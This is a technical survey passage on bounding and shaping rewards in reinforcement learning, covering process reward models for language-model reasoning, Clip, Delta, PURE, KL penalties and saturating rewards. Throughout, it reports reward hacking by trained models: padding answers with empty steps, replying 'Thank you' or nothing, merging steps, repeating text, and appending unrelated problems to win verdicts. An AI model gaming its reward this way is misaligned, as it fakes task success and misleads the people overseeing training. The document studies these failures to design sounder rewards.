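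The experiment also tests the stalling argument only indirectly. The argument is about the total reward of an episode, but ViStep-RL strengthens or weakens each action mainly by comparing that action's own reward with the rewards of other actions at a similar stage. Under the cumulative reward, an action that changes nothing still receives the current potential, so training can reinforce idle actions directly, even if the agent hasn't learned that stalling increases the total.

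### Measuring progress honestly

A progress reward adds up to zero over a loop only if the measured potential falls when the agent loses progress. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover were rewarded for each shield point they removed but not penalized when the points came back. A designer could have used the negative of the enemies' total remaining hit points and shield points as the potential. Recovery would then have subtracted as much reward as the agents earned by damaging the shields again.

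Chen and colleagues' checking program withdraws credit in a similar way. If the agent corrupts a saved note, the subgoal that produced the note and every subgoal that depends on it lose their verification. In another version of the agent, the final answer could earn credit before its prerequisites were verified, and strict completion fell from 25.8 to 23.4 percent on the 500 episodes and from 15.5 to 14.5 percent on the held-out ones.

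Rewarding changes in potential also limits the effect of accidental measurement errors. If the measured potential is never wrong by more than 0.1, the total progress reward for an episode is wrong by at most 0.2, however long the episode lasts. A cumulative reward over 32 steps could be wrong by 3.2. Single actions can still receive the wrong reward, which matters for a method like ViStep-RL that learns from each action separately.

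How much harm a false potential can do depends on whether the agent keeps it at the end. In the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe, the agent gives the whole potential back, so even a badly wrong potential doesn't change which policy is best. ViStep-RL and *Tev* leave some or all of it in the final reward. An agent can then increase its return by raising the measured potential without doing the work, provided it keeps the potential high until the end. The total is still bounded, at 1 in ViStep-RL, but the designer has to trust the checking program.

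### What the guarantee leaves to training

A potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make it harder or easier to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows why for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state, and corrects them as it goes. One learner starts with a table Q and receives the shaping reward. Another starts with Φ(s) added to every entry and receives only the ordinary reward r. After the same move, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

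$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the second in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr]$$

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can come out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. The tables therefore change by the same amounts as long as the learners have the same experience. The learners also choose actions in the same way if the choice depends only on differences between the estimates, as in most standard methods.

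A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and the best guess is the true value. For the courier with γ = 0.99, the true value is 60.5 at the waypoint and rises to 100 at the door. With this potential, every correct step, including the handover, earns exactly 0 in total, and each step of waiting at the waypoint loses about 0.6. The courier can therefore learn that waiting is a mistake from the step itself, instead of from a delivery 50 steps away.

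A poor guess can slow learning badly. Wiewiora warns that when the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even a perfect potential does not help much if the rest of the table starts at the wrong values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the true values as its potential. The agent learned quickly when the table started at 0, but when it started at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looks better than the correct one, which earns 0, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, the agent can get stuck on a wrong action it happened to try early.

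Wiewiora's equivalence is exact for agents that store their values in a table. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it carries over to neural networks, which most designers now train. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with neural networks, agents saw only a small part of the grid around them, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal. When the distance followed the shortest open path, agents learned to cross a line of lava faster than without shaping. When it was the straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no clear benefit.

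The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Falling in ends the episode, so the potential rises from a negative number to zero, the value required at the end of an episode. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal adds any further reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has just started learning reacts to the rewards of single steps. The designer of a robot that can damage itself would have to deal with this separately, since the theorem applies only to the agent's best policies, not to its behaviour during training.

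In a grid with a wall instead of lava and the smallest field of view, several of their agents trained with the shortest-path potential also got stuck circling and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still that a negative potential produces, so they added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end, which turned that reward into a penalty. The agents still circled, and the cause is still unknown. An agent that circles during training may therefore have a reward function that rewards circling, as in the bicycle example, or a sound one that it has failed to learn from. The designer can tell which by adding up the reward around one loop.

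## Bounding rewards for single reasoning steps

A progress reward needs a measure of how far along the task is. For the courier that measure is distance, but nobody has a formula for how close half a page of algebra is to a solution. Developers who train language models to reason therefore often use a process reward model. This is a network that takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, usually by estimating how likely it is to be correct. The main alternative is a verifiable reward, which a program gives when the final answer matches a known one. A verifiable reward is harder to exploit, but it doesn't identify which steps helped.

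A process reward model learns from labelled steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used dataset needed 800,000 human labels to cover only 12,000 problems. To avoid this labelling work, many developers have another model finish the solution several times from each step, and label the step according to whether those attempts reach the right answer.

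In the simplest scheme, the designer adds the step scores to the reward for a correct answer. If a solution has K steps with scores s₁ to s_K, its return is

$$G = \alpha\,(s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_K) + \beta\,C$$

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α and β are weights. With scores between 0 and 1, the process term is bounded per step, but its total can reach αK, and the model decides how large K is. A harmless extra step then works like a step of waiting at the waypoint.

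### Correct steps that solve nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented this early in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems, once with a reward for correct answers alone and once with process scores added. The reward for correct answers alone raised accuracy on MATH, a test of competition problems, from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. With process scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data and later fell further.

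The model had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing to the solution. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and a few lines later "Solve", which scored 0.93, without doing any arithmetic. Later, a step with only an emoji scored 0.20 and the word "nothing" scored 0.13. Even these low scores were positive, so each step added to the return, which reached 146.42 for the whole answer.

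The labels help explain the high scores. Gao and colleagues labelled a step correct if any of eight completions from that point reached the right answer. An empty remark doesn't stop a capable model from finishing the problem, so the remark counts as a correct step. In their main experiments, a correct answer earned 5 and the step scores had a weight of 1, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem.

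Some common remedies failed. Standardising the process scores kept accuracy at 29.7 percent after two passes through the data, but accuracy was down to 12.4 percent after five, so a designer who stopped early would have missed the failure. Gao and colleagues also padded solutions by hand and compared their returns with those of the originals. Subtracting a fixed amount per step still gave higher returns to some solutions padded with nonsense, and dividing the total by the number of steps gave a higher return to a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times.

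### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and pays nothing for whatever remains above zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward, because the reward for correctness already covers it:

$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r_{K-1} = s_{K-1}, \qquad r_K = 0$$

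When these payments are added up, everything cancels except s₁.

A hypothetical five-step answer has scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Inserting 15 filler steps before the last one makes it twenty steps long. The table gives the total process reward, with a weight of 1 and a Clip threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | Five steps | Twenty steps, each filler scoring 0.90 | Twenty steps, each filler scoring 0.20 |
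|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.55 | 18.05 | 7.55 |
| Clip | −0.05 | −0.05 | −10.55 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under Clip, every step's reward is zero or negative, so the model can't gain by adding steps. It can gain by leaving out a step likely to score below the threshold, even a necessary one, so Clip favours shorter answers.

Delta can still give the model an incentive to add filler steps, even though its totals look neutral. The training algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Gao and colleagues prove that, under Delta, this credit is the step's own score plus the reward for correctness, except at the last step, which gets only the reward for correctness. If the model could finish now, finishing would earn the reward for correctness, while adding a filler step that scores 0.90 would earn the same reward plus 0.90. Delta subtracts the filler's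 score from the reward for the previous step, which the model has already taken, so the subtraction doesn't affect the choice. The courier under MONA faced the same comparison and stayed at the waypoint. Gao and colleagues report no drift towards filler steps in their Delta runs. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because no filler step then has a score above zero.

| Reward, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answers |
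|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed process scores, one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The repairs turn a harmful reward into a slightly helpful one. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, training with both repairs changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the correctness reward alone. When the models sampled their answers, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

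### Valuing an answer by its worst step

Developers also use process reward models to choose the best of many finished answers, and there they usually rank each answer by its lowest score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, carried this rule over to training in a method they call PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score in an answer of n steps, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \ldots, s_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

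Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame, because they can't change the minimum. In the invented example, the five-step answer is worth 0.85. Adding filler steps that score 0.90 doesn't change that value, but adding ones that score 0.20 lowers it to 0.20.

Existing training code adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues change the scores beforehand and leave the code alone:

$$s_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_i$$

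The fraction gives low scores more weight. As the temperature T approaches 0, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight, and the sum of the new scores approaches the lowest original score.

Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a real training example, a geometry problem with complex numbers. The model spent three steps thinking about the problem and six solving it, and went wrong partway through the solution. Their process reward model gives wrong steps negative scores.

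| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by PURE, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

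Summing makes the thinking steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including the two with good scores, so the model learns to think without solving. If it had stopped after step 3, its total would have been 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. PURE makes every step less likely, and it reduces the likelihood of step 5, the first wrong one, the most.

Whether padding raises the reward depends on the temperature. At T = 1, adding 15 thinking steps with scores of 0.97 to this answer would raise its total from −0.14 to 0.30, so padding would be rewarded again. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used in their main experiments, the worst step has 82 percent of the weight, and the same padding barely changes the total.

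### What PURE achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, even with some verifiable rewards mixed in. Its average score on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent by step 80. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable over the first 200 steps. Models trained with process rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in about 30 percent of the steps taken by models trained with verifiable rewards.

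| Base model | Untrained | Verifiable rewards only | PURE, process rewards only | PURE with 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

In the last column, the training program had the correct answers to only about 800 of the problems. This mixture did best for all three models, but its 53.3 percent average depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5 percent there and the other two trained versions 60 percent, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0 percent and the other two versions about 45.3 percent each. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint saved during each run, which hides any later decline.

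In the run with process rewards alone, the process reward rose at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the process reward model, and they call it inevitable with current process reward models.

### Answers with one step or none

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits. In one, the model planned without solving, as in the geometry example. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in a number. They blame the way summing widens the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring steps.

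In another case, the model stopped leaving blank lines, which the software uses to split answers into steps, so its whole solution counted as a single step. The cause was the baseline, an average over other answers to the same question that is subtracted during training to show whether an answer is better than usual. One version of PURE subtracted the average score per step at every step. If that average is 0.1, a two-step answer loses 0.2 and a twenty-step answer loses 2, even if their worst steps are equally good. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that doesn't accumulate over steps.

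The exploit that ended the runs without verifiable rewards was an answer with no reasoning, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty string. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, which reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows. A polite opening contains no error, so it scores well. The minimum rule adds to the problem because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the model has no incentive to continue after one high-scoring step. Including some verifiable rewards prevents this, since such answers are never correct.

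Even with verifiable rewards in the mixture, training collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. Four steps earlier, the checking program had begun to accept some long, highly repetitive answers as correct. Giving those answers no reward helped little, because the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms that the repetition measure missed.

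### How averaging changes the number of steps

Averaging the scores looks like a neutral way to bound them, since the average never exceeds the highest score. Rahman and colleagues tried it with a reward of

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where k of the n steps are correct according to the process reward model, and y is 1 if that model accepts the whole solution. The model began to split simple arithmetic into tiny steps. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on. If the process reward model rejects one step, the share of correct steps is 18/19 in the short version and 38/39 in the long one. This adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But the training algorithm compares answers to the same question and divides by their spread, so when all the answers get the same verdict, even a small difference can have a large effect. This reward gave the lowest accuracy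 of the four formulas they compared.

Another of their formulas gives each correct step in an n-step solution 1/n and each incorrect step −1/n. Models responded by putting whole solutions into one step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since a single correct step earns 1 while each of five correct steps earns a fifth. That can't be the full explanation, because the five steps also earn 1 in total. The formula also subtracts an average at every step, as in the version of PURE that produced one-step answers, and this penalises longer solutions.

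Rahman and colleagues had more success with a single reward per answer. Their process reward model checks each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, but only the verdict counts toward the reward. The model trained this way averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known answers. Without strict format rules, though, models got undeserved favorable verdicts by appending an unrelated problem that they could solve.

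A bounded score can also fail because it ignores repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques of answers and rewards it for matching critiques written by people. The first version measured recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. The next version used a score that also counted irrelevant critiques against the model. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then changed the program that compares critiques so that it checks for repeated arguments first.

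### Paying for a better chance of success

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, pay instead for the change in the chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is p_k after step k, the payment for the step is

$$p_k - p_{k-1}$$

The reward for each step is the change in a potential, here the chance of success, so a filler step that leaves this chance unchanged earns nothing. Over a complete answer, the rewards add up to 1 − p₀ if the answer is right and −p₀ if it is wrong, where p₀ is the chance of success before the first step.

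The chance of reaching a correct answer depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and argue that it should not be the model being trained. Standard algorithms already compare each step with the trained model's average, so a reward based on that model's chance of success would give the same training signal as a reward for correctness alone. A prover that almost always fails doesn't help either, because its chance of success stays near zero whatever the step.

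A prover can also be too strong. Suppose a step raises the trained model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. For a prover that makes four attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, the chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step earns a clear reward. A prover with 100 attempts succeeds almost every time before and after the step, so the reward is close to zero. Setlur and colleagues found that provers with a few attempts worked best, and that even a prover weaker than the trained model can help.

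Training with their method was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with a reward model that scores only complete answers, and accuracy was more than 6 percent higher. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2 percent. A network has to estimate the rewards. If it estimates each change in the chance of success directly, instead of estimating the chance before and after the step, it may slightly overestimate every change, and those errors add up with the number of steps.

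For some tasks, a program can measure progress exactly. *Tev* divides each agent task into checkable states whose weights add up to 1, so the total reward is bounded without a learned scorer. Before a task enters training, its builders confirm that the untouched starting files and a set of deliberate attempts to cheat all score 0. The program that scores progress shares no code with the one that checks the final result, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the other.

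### Tying the steps to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a network to predict h_t, the chance that step t is where the reasoning goes wrong, given that every earlier step was sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − h_t), and the total is

$$\sum_{t} \log(1-h_t) = \log \prod_{t} (1-h_t)$$

The product is the estimated chance that the whole solution is right, so the total can't exceed 0. If every step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, five steps total −0.10 and twenty total −0.40. The rule favours leaving out doubtful steps, but if the network is accurate, an answer that leaves out too much should count as wrong.

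Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from the shaping theorem, but the theorem's guarantee that the best policies stay the same can't explain why the reward works. Their original reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is already equally good, and an addition that preserved this would give the model nothing to learn. The model learns because its total reward still includes the final potential.

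Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with the new method and without any known answers, averaged 48.5 percent over six benchmarks. It averaged 42.2 percent when trained with PURE and 36.9 percent with an ordinary process reward model, where its outputs became long and repetitive. Scores on individual benchmarks are noisy. Adding verifiable rewards lowered the new method's score on the 2024 AIME from 43.3 to 33.3 percent, a difference of three problems out of 30.

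Zhang and colleagues also took the logarithm of an ordinary process reward model's scores. The sum of these logarithms can't exceed 0 either, yet answers shrank and accuracy stayed far below that of their own method. Answers also shrank when they used 1 − h_t as the reward instead of its logarithm, although this makes each step's reward positive and so should have favoured more steps. A ceiling on the total reward is therefore not enough to keep training stable, and whether extra steps raise or lower that total does not always predict whether answers get longer or shorter.

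A simpler approach is to reward good steps only when the final answer is right. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions from long texts and adds a reward for mentioning the relevant facts. When wrong answers could also receive this reward, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model increasingly listed likely-looking names from the text. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also recommends making credit for steps depend on final success.

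An agent rewarded for individual steps can keep preparing instead of finishing its task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent with a fixed process reward kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell after update 30. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 corrected this. On three types of task, the agent then did about as well as one trained on outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for the agent trained on outcomes alone.

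### Paying only for a new best

A designer who wants to reward gains without charging for losses can pay only when the model beats its own record. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, measures after each step how likely the model considers the known correct answer. The 2026 method uses ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token, and the payment is

$$g_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \ell_k - \max(\ell_0, \ldots, \ell_{k-1})\bigr)$$

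If ℓ goes from −2.0 to −1.5, −1.8, −1.2 and −1.6, the payments are 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.8, the distance from the start to the best value. Because a log-probability can't exceed 0, the total can't exceed −ℓ₀, which is 2.0 here. Paying for every increase would have repeated the mistake of the bicycle experiment, because the total could grow without limit as ℓ fell and rose again.

Unlike a reward based on the change in potential, this rule lets the model keep its reward when its reasoning later gets worse. A model that reaches the right idea and then abandons it gets as much reward under this rule as one that keeps it, so only the separate reward for correctness distinguishes them. The method also assigns credit less precisely than the formula suggests, because training adds up the rewards and gives every reasoning token in the answer the same credit. The paper reports higher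 accuracy with this method than with training on outcomes alone.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, and gives credit only when the failed attempt matches a later point in the successful one than any it has already matched. Without that condition, an agent that kept returning to similar situations collected credit each time, and the success rate fell by 3.6 percentage points to 90.1 percent.

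### Choosing a rule

The experiments with PURE support using known answers alongside whichever step rule is chosen, even if the designer has them for only a tenth of the problems. The ceilings below are for the process reward alone and assume a weight of 1 and scores of at most 1.

| Rule | Ceiling | New incentive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | none, grows with the number of steps | pad the answer, or think without solving | 11.2% on MATH against 30.6% for correctness alone (Gao and colleagues); collapse at step 25 (Cheng and colleagues) |
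| Clip | 0 | leave out steps that may score low | 30.3% on MATH |
| Delta | score of the first step | put off the last step, unless Clip comes first | 30.7% on MATH, 31.4% with Clip |
| Minimum (PURE) | 1 | stop after one safe step | 49.3% against 48.3% for verifiable rewards, then failure at step 270 |
| Average | 1 | split the work into tiny steps | 19 steps became 39 (Rahman and colleagues) |
| Change in chance of success | 1 minus the starting chance | exploit errors in the estimates | over 6% more accurate than scoring whole answers (Setlur and colleagues) |
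| Conditional, log(1 − h) | 0 | leave out doubtful steps | 48.5% against 42.2% for PURE, one base model (Zhang and colleagues) |
| New best | distance from the start to certainty | reach a high point without keeping it | removing the record cost an agent 3.6 points |

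## Bounding the score of a learned reward model

Many developers avoid the problem of adding up step scores by giving a language model one reward for its whole answer. When a program can't check the answer, as with advice or a summary, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Because each answer gets only one score, the language model can't collect more reward by repeating a step, but the score has no upper limit.

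Developers fit a reward model to comparisons. A person, or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the scores r until they predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A lead of 1 point predicts that y wins 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 5 points predicts 99.3 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The comparisons also do little to limit how high a score can go. A lead of 10 points predicts 99.995 percent, which fits the data almost as well as a lead of 5, but a policy trained on the score gains twice as much from it. If one kind of answer wins every comparison, the fit keeps improving as its lead grows.

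### Length as a feature that keeps paying

Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.01 to an answer's score for each word. An answer that is 50 words longer than another gains an extra 0.5 points, which raises its predicted chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent. That may match what people prefer. But a policy that writes 1,000 extra words gains 10 points, and there is no comparison in the data to show that this score is wrong. Each extra word then adds reward, as each step of waiting at the waypoint does, until the answer reaches its token limit.

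Reward models do learn such shortcuts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which ordinary reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. Reward models can also be biased against length. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct one. The padding raised the average length from 171 words to 477. An older model did no better than chance on the first comparison but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward length, penalised the padding and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer higher. Adding a length penalty to one of these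 models would make this error worse.

The link between answer length and reward score can look small in ordinary data. *PIKA* (2025), a project that builds training data, scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer scored highest 30.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. These figures are only weak evidence that the link stays small during training, because training pushes a policy towards answers that are rare in such data.

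### Charging for departure from the starting model

The usual protection is a charge for departing from the model that training started with, since the reward model is most reliable on answers like those it has seen. The size of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The divergence is measured in nats. Training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence, so β is the amount deducted from the score for each nat.

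The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). *GARDO* (2025), a training method for image generators, applies this formula to a pair of outputs ranked in the wrong order. If two outputs start out equally likely and β is 1, the one that scores 2 points higher becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other, even if it is worse. The penalty limits how much the ranking error changes the probabilities but doesn't correct the ranking.

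The charge depends on how much the probabilities change, not on how high the scores are. Suppose the starting model produces a certain worthless output once in a million answers, and training raises this to 1 percent. The cost is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

If the output scores 1,000 points above the average, the mean score rises by about 10. β would have to exceed about 120 for the penalty on this change to outweigh the gain, and at that value a good answer with a 2-point lead would become less than 2 percent more likely. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean can rise by at most 0.01, and a β of about 0.12 is enough.

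### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the sum of an answer's usefulness and an error. They prove that if scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows.

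The proof raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, because a share c/t of the answers now scores more than t. If the starting probability of exceeding t was q, the KL divergence from the starting distribution is at most about (c/t) ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, with an exponential one, q = e^(−t), for c = 10.

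| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

This part of the argument assumes that the average score under the starting model is finite, but not that the error is independent of usefulness. For language models, it also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does when a reward model scores whole answers. To conclude that the policy becomes no more useful, Kwa and colleagues also assume that usefulness is light-tailed. A small KL divergence can then shift average usefulness only slightly, while the score rises without limit.

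But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can make the best policy as useful as you like. They acknowledge that the error does not seem to be independent of usefulness in practice. Their first theorem does not show that training will find the bad policies, and they think score and divergence would more likely grow together.

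They found little sign of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with one of the two. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1340). Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean by about 0.02, a much smaller gain per nat than in the invented example above. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer texts with higher scores.

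Training against a reward model may also give its scores heavier tails than random sampling reveals. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavy upper tail. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose at first and then fell.

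In another experiment, they deliberately made the tail of the score distribution heavy by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training again rose and then collapsed. The spacing of the scores can therefore do harm even when their order stays the same.

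Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which charges more for large increases in probability. In its order-2 form it is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million output to 1 percent gives a divergence of 4.6 nats by this measure instead of 0.08. Under a limit of 0.08 nats, the policy could raise it to only about 0.03 percent. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in average score for a broad family of heavy tails, and in their experiments the stronger model's score levelled off instead of collapsing.

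A ceiling on the score removes the heavy tail, but the designer has to apply it to each answer before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn against squashing the average instead. In the example, one answer in a hundred raises the average by 10, which is enough to bring a squashed average almost to its maximum. Improving the other 99 answers would then add almost no reward.

### Turning the score into a preference

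Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a saturating reward called Preference As Reward, or PAR. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model fitted to people's choices.) The starting model writes a reference answer to the same prompt, and the policy's reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}}$$

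This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer beats the reference. With several reference answers, the method averages these probabilities, but one reference worked about as well as ten.

| Lead over the reference | PAR reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
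| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Subtracting the reference score starts training at the steepest part of the curve. In Fu and colleagues' tests, versions without this subtraction had lower win rates. With a curve that started flat and then rose abruptly, the model learned slowly and later hacked the reward.

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, trained with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, with another language model judging each trained policy's answers against the starting model's. The win rate is corrected for answer length.

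| Reward | Fixed ceiling | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | – | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | no | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score with a separate length part removed (ODIN) | no | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Raw score, standardised | no | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Raw score, clipped near its running mean | no, it moves | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Five reward models merged into one (WARM) | no | 60.7% | 1,073 |
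| Logarithm of a sigmoid | yes, 0 | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Raw score, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | yes, 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | yes, 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

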